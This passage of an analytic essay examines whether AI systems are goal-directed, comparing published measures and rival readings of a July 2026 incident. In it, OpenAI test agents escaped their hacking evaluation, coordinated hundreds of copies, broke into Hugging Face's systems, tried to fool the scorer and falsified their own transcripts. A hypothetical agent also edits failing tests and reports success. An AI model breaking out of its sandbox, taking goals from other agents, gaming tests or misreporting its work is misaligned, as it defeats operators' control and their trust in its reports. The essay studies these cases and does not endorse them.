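Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has P = 10,000 bits of optimization to spend, and that producing a network that does x bits of its own searching uses f(x) = x² of them. Training divides the rest evenly among N kinds of situation, and the best choice is x = N/2. With 10 kinds of situation, the network does 5 bits of searching and training supplies 997.5 bits for each kind. With 100 kinds, the network does 50 bits and training supplies 75. More variety therefore shifts the work toward the network. Hubinger and colleagues warned that their model rests on many questionable assumptions. They also suggested that building many narrow AI services, as Drexler proposed, might make learned optimizers less likely.

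"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents as its most alarming case a learned optimizer that behaves well during training only because it expects a chance to pursue its own objective later. The paper calls this analysis speculative. It says the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous learned optimizers, but that whether future systems might "is unknown".

The definition concerns internal search because an observer can read an objective into any behavior, as Shah did with his twitching robot. An objective that a network uses in its search is more informative because it should still guide the network's behavior when circumstances change. But Hubinger and colleagues conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

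### Whether present models count against the paper

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a critic in an online discussion argued that the paper had made a wrong prediction. The critic read it as claiming that a simple way to do well in training is to learn one unified goal and general machinery for achieving it. If so, large networks trained on many tasks should already have unified goals, and the critic thought they didn't. The critic added that anyone who knows enough to describe what training will favor in unknown future systems should also be able to predict present ones.

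Defenders replied that the paper described a possibility that mostly concerned later systems. One said that everything had gone as expected, because GPT-4 was opaque but not very agentic, and the trouble should start with highly agentic systems that understand their own situation. Another thought that both sides had made the same short-term predictions, so neither had earned any credit yet.

The paper's wording supports the defenders, because saying that something is unknown is not predicting it. But the critic has a point about the reasoning. The argument from varied tasks doesn't specify how varied the tasks must be, and language models train on extremely varied text. If these models turned out to do no internal search, that would count against the argument. However, neither side showed what algorithm GPT-4 was running. An apparent lack of unified goals is weaker evidence, since a network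 could use search to pursue a different objective in each conversation.

If the paper's hedges mean that GPT-4 came too early to count against it, they also limit what counts in its favor. A later agent that pursues goals isn't automatically evidence for the paper, because someone still has to show that the agent searches internally.

### Inferring goals from behavior

A purely behavioral test already existed. In May 2018, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two explanations of what a system does. A device reacts to its inputs according to fixed rules, while an agent acts to reach a goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, then:

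P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the behavior if the system is an agent, averaged over its possible goals. D is the probability if it is a device, averaged over its possible rules.

The tests used a triangle moving around a small grid with four colored balloons as possible goals. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation scored about 940 times as high as the device explanation, which made the probability of an agent 99.9%. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device explanation scored much higher. The method still classed the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. Another triangle set off toward one balloon and changed course for a different one. The method classed it as an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, and as a device otherwise.

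A high score means that goals explain the behavior better than reflexes do, given the explanations the observer thought to include. A system can score high without doing any search. Orseau and colleagues discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and useful. Under the 2019 definition, this network isn't an optimizer because it only reacts to the board.

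MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the same idea into a score for a particular utility function. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues that utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n options, the score is:

MEG = average of [log m(d) − log(1/n)]

Here d is the choice the system makes and m(d) is the probability that the best goal-based prediction assigned to that choice. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. "Maximum entropy" means that the prediction is as random as it can be for a given level of success, so it includes no assumptions about the system beyond the goal and how well the system pursues it.

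Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction is also 80%, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting 50% for each direction gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behavior is just as predictable from the same utility function.

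This measure addresses Shah's objection that every policy maximizes something. If the utility function could refer to the system's own actions, any policy without randomness would get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer define utility only over other things, such as where the mouse ends up. As a result, the score depends heavily on which things the observer picks, and a system pursuing something the observer left out can look aimless.

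They also found that an optimal policy's goal-directedness score fell as its official goal became easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. Their experiments used a grid of 40 squares, and they expected the calculation to become impractical for large systems.

### Using ability toward an assigned goal

A weak system can try hard and still fail, so a measure based on success may confuse effort with skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made this complaint about earlier work and defined goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities toward a given goal. One of the researchers was Shah, who had left the term to intuition in 2018. Their formula is:

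GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used all of its ability, even if it failed, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers a model with those errors would build if it took as much care over the whole task as it had over the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random towers average 15 cm, simulated towers 18 cm and the model's real towers 17.1 cm. The real towers are 2.1 cm taller than the random ones and the simulated towers are 3 cm taller, so goal-directedness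 (GD) is 2.1 / 3 = 0.7.

The researchers ran the study in March and April 2025. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

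The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a real property of the models. However, it covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught the models to keep answers short, and a model that pursued brevity very consistently would score low on this test. A high score shows that a model strongly pursues a goal it was assigned, while the default view was mostly about goals that nobody assigned.

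### Consistent preferences and inconsistent failures

The measure closest to the old coherence arguments comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ and some random variation σ:

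P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the gap is zero, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the gap grows. The better this formula predicts a model's answers, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. If preferences were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle like the fruit trader's. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets did. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

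These results count against the idea that a language model's stated preferences are random noise. They are weaker evidence of goals, because nearly all of them concern what a model says it prefers, and stated preferences can be coherent without leading to any action. Mazeika and colleagues note that larger models' preference against having their values changed doesn't show that any model resists such changes.

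A year later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains in its average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Their measure is:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0 for incoherence, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Even on a single question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones but about equally accurate. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues concluded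 that future failures would look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, while a large one has 0.02 and 0.08. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although the large model's variance is less than half the small model's. The two studies are therefore compatible. A model can rank outcomes consistently when it answers with a single letter and still fail in a different way each time it attempts a long task.

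### Looking inside again

None of these measures tests for internal search, and attempts to look inside networks have been less convincing. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposed a definition that is easier to compute and tried it in toy environments. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), part of this work involved training a classifier to recognize goal-directed networks from their internal activity.

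Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can work, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But weights are much harder to interpret than the activity they produce, so this failure doesn't rule out other ways of looking inside a network.

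*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral and representational evidence. It argues that good behavior becomes a weaker sign of good objectives as systems improve, because a system with bad objectives may behave helpfully when that is useful to it. The 2019 paper defined optimizers by their internals for a similar reason.

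### A coding agent that edits its tests

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program with ten bugs. Each bug has a test that fails until someone fixes the bug. The numbers in this example are invented.

The agent can fix nine of the ten bugs when given one at a time, but when given all ten together it fixes only six. It edits the tests for another three so that they pass anyway, and which three varies at random from run to run. It can't fix the tenth bug. In 80% of runs it edits that test too, and in the other 20% it leaves the test failing and reports that it failed.

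Three of the measures give numbers, which depend on whether the scorer uses the original tests or the edited ones:

| Measure | Original tests (does the program work?) | Edited tests (does the report look good?) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everitt and colleagues: share of ability used | 6 / 9 = 0.67 | 9.8 / 10 = 0.98 |
| MacDermott and colleagues: predictability on the tenth bug | 0 | 0.19 |
| Hägele and colleagues: incoherence of errors | 50% | 80% |

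In the first row, random edits pass no tests. The agent looks only partly committed if its goal is a working program, and almost fully committed if its goal is a clean report.

On the tenth bug, the agent chooses between editing the test and leaving it alone. The program stays broken either way, so the choice is no evidence of whether the agent wants it to work, and that goal scores 0. The goal of a clean report scores 0.19, the same as for the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The goal of keeping the tests intact would also score 0.19, because the agent works against it just as predictably.

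With the original tests, the tenth bug contributes 1 to the squared bias. Each of the other nine bugs survives in a third of runs, which adds 1/9 to the squared bias and 2/9 to the variance. The total error is 4 and the variance is 2. With the edited tests, only the tenth ever fails, and its occasional failures contribute mostly to the variance.

Orseau and colleagues would look at how the system tampers with the tests. If it makes the same edit whenever a test keeps failing, a simple rule explains its behavior, and they would class it as a device. If it edits one test, deletes another and replaces the program that runs a third, the goal of getting a clean report explains its behavior better. With A = 0.09 and D = 0.01, the probability that it is an agent would be 90%.

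A questionnaire like the one in *Utility Engineering* might miss the problem. The agent could consistently say that it prefers a working program with failing tests to a broken program with passing ones. Its answers would be coherent, but it would act against them three times in every run.

The 2019 definition can't be applied without evidence from inside the network. The agent might compare possible edits by how good the report will look, or it might have a habit of editing tests that keep failing, and it could make the same edits either way. Even if it does search, tampering need not mean that its objective differs from the one used in training. If developers rewarded passing tests, and edited tests counted, the agent is doing what training favored. This would be reward hacking, and the flaw would be in the developers' objective. Hägele and colleagues make the same distinction by dividing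 bias into a model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They worry that the second kind will dominate wherever developers specify objectives badly.

### Refinement or evasion

Someone who called the coding agent goal-directed in 2026 could cite a published measure in support, and so could someone who denied it. This naturally raises the suspicion that people are changing the definition to protect their side.

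The history of the measures doesn't support that suspicion of the researchers. The behavioral definition is a year older than the paper on learned optimizers, so nobody invented it to defend that paper. The reason Everitt and colleagues gave for departing from earlier measures is unrelated to who was right in 2019, and most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues published the cases in which their own score misleads. People usually refine vague concepts in this way, by finding a case that the old definition handles badly and saying what the new one does better.

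Evasion is more likely when debaters choose among the measures. One way to detect it is to apply the definition someone uses for a disputed case to all the older cases and see whether that person accepts the results that hurt their side. Someone who is evading, rather than refining the concept, will reject those results and want to use the new definition only for the disputed case.

For example, a supporter of the default view might call the coding agent goal-directed because a goal predicts its behavior. AlphaGo's move-picking network met the same standard in 2016. The supporter must then accept that goal-directed systems existed before the debate began and caused no trouble, which weakens the link between goals and danger. A supporter of the optional view might say the agent isn't goal-directed because nobody has found a search process inside it. That supporter can then no longer cite erratic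 failures as evidence that models lack goals, because a system can search for the best action and still carry it out unreliably.

Rajcic and Søgaard would object that there is no correct definition to converge on. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well some formal model fits a system, and that even simple goals have no clear boundaries. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the two usually look the same. Even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right, the test could still be useful, since it measures only whether people apply their chosen definition consistently. But nobody could settle a dispute about the coding agent by appealing to what goal-directedness really is. The two sides would have to agree on a measure, and on which set of tests to count, before they saw the results.

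## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the rival readings of it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person told them to do this; they were trying to beat the test. The two sides had not yet agreed on any measure of goal-directedness, and commentators soon cited the incident in support of almost every position on AI agency, including contradictory ones.

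### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Beginning July 7, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending them to work in isolation. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

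Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The most detailed account of the agents' behavior comes from two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 separate agents communicated through an improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

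Most of the attackers mainly hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how the scorer worked, rather than to find the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and they could have submitted their flags and passed.

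The investigators had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. One agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
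| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software in the agent's own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Some agents gave up their own runs so the group could try experiments that could crash an agent or leave it unable to finish its task. Some agents looked for others with little of their working budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruit agreed, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. It seems to have gone ahead after another agent argued that the result would help hundreds of others.

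The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the attack, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no easy way to report it and did not look for one.

### What the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on July 13, although agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until July 19. It could also redact non-public information from their report. The agreed scope left out how the behavior had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which matter a great deal to the dispute over agency.

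Many of the transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. They found its work unreliable. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agents seem better coordinated or more honest than they were. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

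These limits affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes fairly directly from the records, but the motives depend on an AI model's interpretation. The finding that agents almost never considered telling a human also depends on AI analysis, but it could hold despite a large error. If the search missed nine out of ten cases, the true number would be at most about 60, or less than 5% of the transcripts.

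### The expected result of an old theory

In his July Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander called the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. He compared it to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that also only does what it was told. Instructed to make as many paperclips as possible, that AI converts the whole world into paperclips and kills everyone.

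Alexander drew on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, to explain where such goals come from. Companies want agents, so they train models on tasks such as coding and hacking and reward success. The models then learn to want to succeed at the task in front of them, to repeat whatever worked in training, and to gain abilities that make success more likely in general. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he wrote that he struggled to understand the worldview of people who had changed their minds because of the attack.

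Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, also saw the incident as confirmation. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he argued that better infrastructure and safeguards would not be enough, and that developers would have to fix the training process, which nobody knew how to do. After the investigators published their findings, Platformer quoted him as saying that readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose".

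OpenAI's findings about training fit Alexander's account well. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model, as did the more serious forms of unauthorized communication between agents.

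These findings support a theory about what training rewards, but they don't independently support the claim that intelligence entails goals. This is why commenters on Shah's 2018 post could agree that training had produced the incident and still disagree about it.

Alexander's reading also fits such a wide range of facts that the details of the incident add little support for it. When he wrote his first post, he thought the AI was after an answer key. It later emerged that the agents could already produce the answers and were trying to fool a check that did not exist. Both count as pursuing success at a task, so his theory did not need to change. A general theory should be able to accommodate unexpected details, but doing so doesn't count as predicting them.

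Alexander had asked whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. The investigators found that one agent with access to an email account had asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent refused, saying this would be social engineering, and the first agent accepted the refusal. Agents that cared only about success would have had little reason to hold back. But the restraint was inconsistent, since other agents gave malicious files innocent-looking descriptions.

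Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, worried that people concerned about misalignment would claim too much. In a comment that Alexander reprinted, he wrote that he suspected OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, so the attack did not show that current alignment training fails. The investigators understood that developers had not trained the research model simply to comply with every request. But OpenAI redacted some details of its training, so outsiders still cannot tell how much alignment training it received.

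### Single-minded pursuit of an assigned goal

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, said in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) that the model found an unexpected way to follow the goal it was set but "didn’t deviate from that fundamental goal". He said it would be more worrying if a model pretended to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* took a similar view.

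Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke in July, more than a month before the two main reports came out. The labels in the table support him, since 97 of the 100 agents seemed to be looking for information that might help them pass the test. But their assigned goal is unclear. They had been instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that any other method would fail. If the goal was to do the task as written, the agents abandoned it long before they attacked Hugging Face.

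If the goal was to get a passing score by any means, they stuck to it. But no instruction gave them that goal, and they probably acquired it from training. Calling it "assigned" stretches the word to include whatever training happened to reward. The default view is partly about goals like this, which developers produce without intending to.

Some of the assignments also came from other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that recognized it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped. Another agent then posted permission with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed. OpenAI lists adopting goals from other agents as one of four patterns of misbehavior that contributed to the incident. No human had assigned those goals, although OpenAI had trained the model to take on work from other agents in other settings.

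Ó hÉigeartaigh also saw no sign that the models had tried to mislead their users. The investigators later found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, only rarely about hiding anything from people. This was still deception, but it was meant to pass the test and not to conceal a different aim, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's main distinction still holds.

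### No sign of self-preservation

The philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes the goals of AI agents from those of evolved animals. In a discussion on his newsletter, he wrote that the agents behind the attack had short-sighted objectives given to them by people, and no stake in their own continued existence. He pointed out that there was no evidence that they resisted shutdown once people discovered the attack. He added that a chess engine tries single-mindedly to win but doesn't care if someone switches it off just before checkmate.

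The lack of resistance is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. The investigators think something outside the agents ended their runs unexpectedly. An agent can't resist a shutdown it doesn't know is coming, whereas the models in the earlier shutdown experiments received a warning.

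The runs that agents gave up are better evidence for Boudry's view, because an agent that valued its own continuation above everything else would not volunteer for an experiment likely to end it.

But those runs also count against Shah's January 2019 expectation that reinforcement learning agents would pursue goals only within the current episode, which here means one agent's run. Such an agent would gain nothing from information that arrives after its run ends. Yet several agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had finished. One wrote that it would never see the result and called the act altruistic. The agent that had started the board also passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget.

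How much the agents had to care about each other depends on what they gave up. Suppose an experiment will certainly end an agent's own chance p of passing, but will raise the chance of each of n other agents by d. If the agent gives another agent's success a weight w relative to its own, it should volunteer when:

w × n × d > p

If an experiment would give each of 300 other agents an extra 1% chance of passing, the expected gain is three passes. An agent with a 1% chance of passing should then volunteer if w is above 0.0033, while an agent with a 50% chance should volunteer only if w is above 0.17. These numbers are invented, but most known volunteers resembled the first agent, because they had little budget left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Even very slight concern for other agents could therefore explain what they did.

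One agent's change of mind fits this calculation. It had come up with the idea of sending information back after a run ended, and had prepared to do so itself. Minutes before submitting its answer, it decided that the small benefit didn't justify the risk to its own task, and removed what it had prepared.

The agents might not have cared about each other. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams when they had a tool for it, and believes they carried this behavior over to situations without the tool. A habit of helping any agent that asks would also lead agents to sacrifice their own runs.

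### Poorly secured infrastructure

In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the incident a story about a company that had neglected basic engineering. In her view, talk of autonomy or intent is convenient for OpenAI because it shifts responsibility onto the models while making them seem extremely powerful. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown, made a related point in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, where he said of accounts the agents had reached on other services that "the front door was left open".

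The evidence about OpenAI's security strongly supports Khlaaf. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. One of its teams had noticed an agent using an earlier message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was therefore responsible for a preventable failure, whether or not the agents had intentions.

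Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to or why hundreds of them worked together once they could. OpenAI did have some security in place, since the agents had to find several previously unknown flaws. Khlaaf could be right about who was to blame and still be wrong to deny that the agents acted autonomously.

OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, then repeated the test with the instructions and supporting software used in its commercial products. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100. A supporter of the optional view can reasonably take this to mean that the behavior depends on how people deploy a model. As in the shutdown experiments, fairly ordinary changes to a model's instructions and setting had a large effect.

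A supporter of the default view could reply that the model behaved dangerously when nobody took those steps. Even if the extra instructions cut the share of agents that attacked from half to 0.5%, a test with 20,000 agents would still produce 100 attackers. About 50 agents were enough to get the July message board going within a few hours.

### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later listed five things she had been very wrong about before the investigation:

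- **Scale:** she had expected a few agents, or several that one agent had started, but found hundreds of separate ones working together.
- **Communication:** she had thought that agents might occasionally see each other's files, but they had built several message boards.
- **Goals:** she had assumed they wanted to steal the answers.
- **Altruism:** she had not expected agents to risk their own tasks for others.
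- **Falsified records:** she was surprised by how much effort they put into altering their transcripts.

Cotra concluded that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier. She thought that within six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

Cotra's list is useful because it records what a well-informed person already worried about AI takeover had expected. Alexander was not surprised, but he was judging the general kind of event, while Cotra was judging its details. Theories of AI risk may have led people to expect that agents would break rules to succeed, but they evidently didn't lead Cotra to expect over a thousand agents making sacrifices for one another. Supporters of the default view should therefore be careful about claiming that detail as a successful prediction.

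Her comparison with a takeover is more speculative because it depends on future agents trying to deceive people over a long period. She acknowledged that the agents in this incident had not tried very hard to be sneaky. They might have been able to hide much more, but the investigators found little sign that they tried to.

### Planning autonomy and an independent final goal

People who argue about whether the agents were autonomous often mean different things by "autonomous". Venkatesh Rao, in an essay written with AI assistance, distinguishes autonomy in planning from autonomy in choosing goals. A system plans autonomously if it works out its own steps and intermediate aims without a person directing it. It has an independent final goal if it pursues, for its own sake, something nobody assigned.

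The agents clearly had planning autonomy. No human was directing them as they divided a large project into parts, assigned each other work, and set rules for vetoing risky actions. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. Coordination was far from perfect, and agents sometimes ignored requests to stop or overwrote each other's work. But the investigators judged that the group had achieved things that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have.

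An independent final goal is harder to establish. The best candidate is the good of the group, since the agents showed little interest in their own survival. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began seeking access and information that might be useful to what they called "the swarm" or "the collective".

There are at least three explanations for why agents helped the group. They might have expected the group's discoveries to improve their own scores. This probably explains many cases, but not the agents that sent back information after their own runs had ended. Those agents might have been following a habit of cooperation that training had rewarded, or they might have valued other agents' success for its own sake.

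Neither the agents' words nor their actions show which explanation is right. An agent can write about altruism because it has learned how people talk about teamwork, and the AI model that analyzed the transcripts tended to accept such descriptions. Nearly all the agents on the board wanted to defeat the same scorer, so helping another agent usually also meant working on the shared problem.

However, the agents did not need an independent final goal to carry out the attack, because wanting to pass the test gave them enough reason to seek credentials and infrastructure. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 appeared to want these. These instrumental goals arose from a task that OpenAI had set and a desire for high scores that its training had probably strengthened. Ó hÉigeartaigh may therefore be right that the agents never had a goal of their own, but that would not make them much less dangerous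 to a company whose servers they broke into.

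## Which observations would have separated the two views

Commentators could fit the Hugging Face incident to almost any position on AI agency because neither the default view nor the optional view had ruled out much of what happened. The other five cases have the same problem, often for the same reasons.

### What the six cases have in common

People often read claims about AI at the limit of capability as claims about the AI of their own time. Shah's economic argument concerned superintelligent systems, Hubinger and colleagues mostly had in mind systems more advanced than those of 2019, and Yudkowsky's coherence argument applied to agents under very strong optimization. Yet a critic counted GPT-4 against the paper on learned optimizers, and a commenter counted the Hugging Face agents in favor of the coherence argument. Both verdicts depend on a further claim about how far below the limit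 the effect should start to appear, and the original texts contain no such claim.

Years later, readers can also easily remember a forecast's scenario and forget its hedge. Drexler warned in 2019 that harmful agents could emerge unintentionally, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the danger from future systems was unknown, and Shah only asked readers to imagine an agent that plans for a single day. An author's defenders may be tempted to cite the hedge when a forecast goes badly and omit it when one goes well. A hedge should count in both cases, so someone who gave an outcome a 50% chance shouldn't lose much credit if it fails to happen or gain much if it does.

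Much of the evidence people cite is consistent with both views. Shah and Drexler both expected companies to sell agents of some kind. When their instructions don't cover shutdown, models avoid it to finish a task, which fits both Russell's coffee robot example and LeCun's opinion that designers need to add safeguards.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from people whose work involved commenting or advising on politics and economics. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* draws on about 28,000 predictions by 284 of these experts. Some also had to state in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Tetlock could use the ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, to calculate how much each expert should revise their confidence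 in their own view once the outcome was known.

Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory and says that a coup is 20% likely if the theory is right and 60% likely if the rival theory is. If the coup happens, the expert's odds in favor of the theory should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 1.33, or 57% confidence. Tetlock found that when events favored the rival theory, experts usually lowered their confidence less than their own estimates implied. CXO Advisory, an investment research site that summarizes Tetlock's book, lists some of the defenses they used: their timing was off, the predicted outcome had almost happened, or they had been unlucky.

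Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts used these defenses selectively. They readily accepted that history had almost gone another way when this rescued one of their forecasts, but resisted similar suggestions that threatened their explanation of the past. Both tendencies were stronger in experts with a high need for closure, meaning a preference for simple and final answers.

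Both sides of the AI debate can defend a failed forecast as "almost right." In 2023, Drexler judged that his forecast of specialized systems had been wrong about the systems but right about their roles. On the default side, Cotra said the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. She meant this as a warning, but someone who had predicted a takeover by now could use it to defend that forecast.

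Both sides also defend their forecasts by saying that the predicted developments have not happened yet. Defenders of the paper on learned optimizers argued that the trouble should start only with highly agentic systems. Drexler argued in 2025 that smaller models will supply detailed knowledge to larger ones, which places some of the specialization he expected in the future. This defense is sometimes correct. In 2018 and 2019, one alignment researcher expected reinforcement learning to take up most training compute, then conceded in 2023 that this was wrong. After reasoning models appeared, a reader suggested that the concession had been premature.

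Tetlock also recorded experts who admitted an error but called it the right mistake to make. A similar defense in the AI debate is that someone was wrong for the right reasons. Alexander at first wrongly thought the Hugging Face agents were trying to get an answer key, but he was right that they wanted to succeed at the task. LeCun wrongly expected designers to build in safeguards against shutdown resistance without being asked, but he was right that simple safeguards would work for most models.

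Any of these defenses may be true, so using one isn't proof of bad faith. Tetlock's result suggests checking whether the person would accept the same reasoning after a successful forecast. Someone who counts the incident as nearly a takeover should also accept that it nearly didn't happen, because OpenAI had a monitoring system that it did not run on those tests. Some people concede that they were wrong, as Shah did when he later wrote that he had expected ordinary deep learning to generalize too poorly to lead to AGI, and that this was clearly wrong.

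### Eight observations and their probabilities

Nobody in the 2019 debate gave numerical probabilities, as Tetlock asked his experts to do, so those in the table are the writer's estimates. Each range covers the probabilities a reasonable supporter of the view might have given in 2019 that researchers would see the thing described. The estimates assume that AI able to do a day's skilled work exists, so neither view gets credit for having expected it sooner.

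A ratio above 1 favors the default view and a ratio below 1 favors the optional view. For behavior that survives clear instructions, the ratio ranges from 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 to 0.70 / 0.05 = 14. Not seeing this behavior favors the optional view, with a ratio between 0.30 / 0.95 ≈ 0.3 and 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

| Observation | Default view | Optional view | Ratio if seen | Ratio if not seen | By December 2026 |
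| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies sell AI agents in large numbers | 85–95% | 75–90% | 0.9–1.3 | 0.2–1.5 | Seen |
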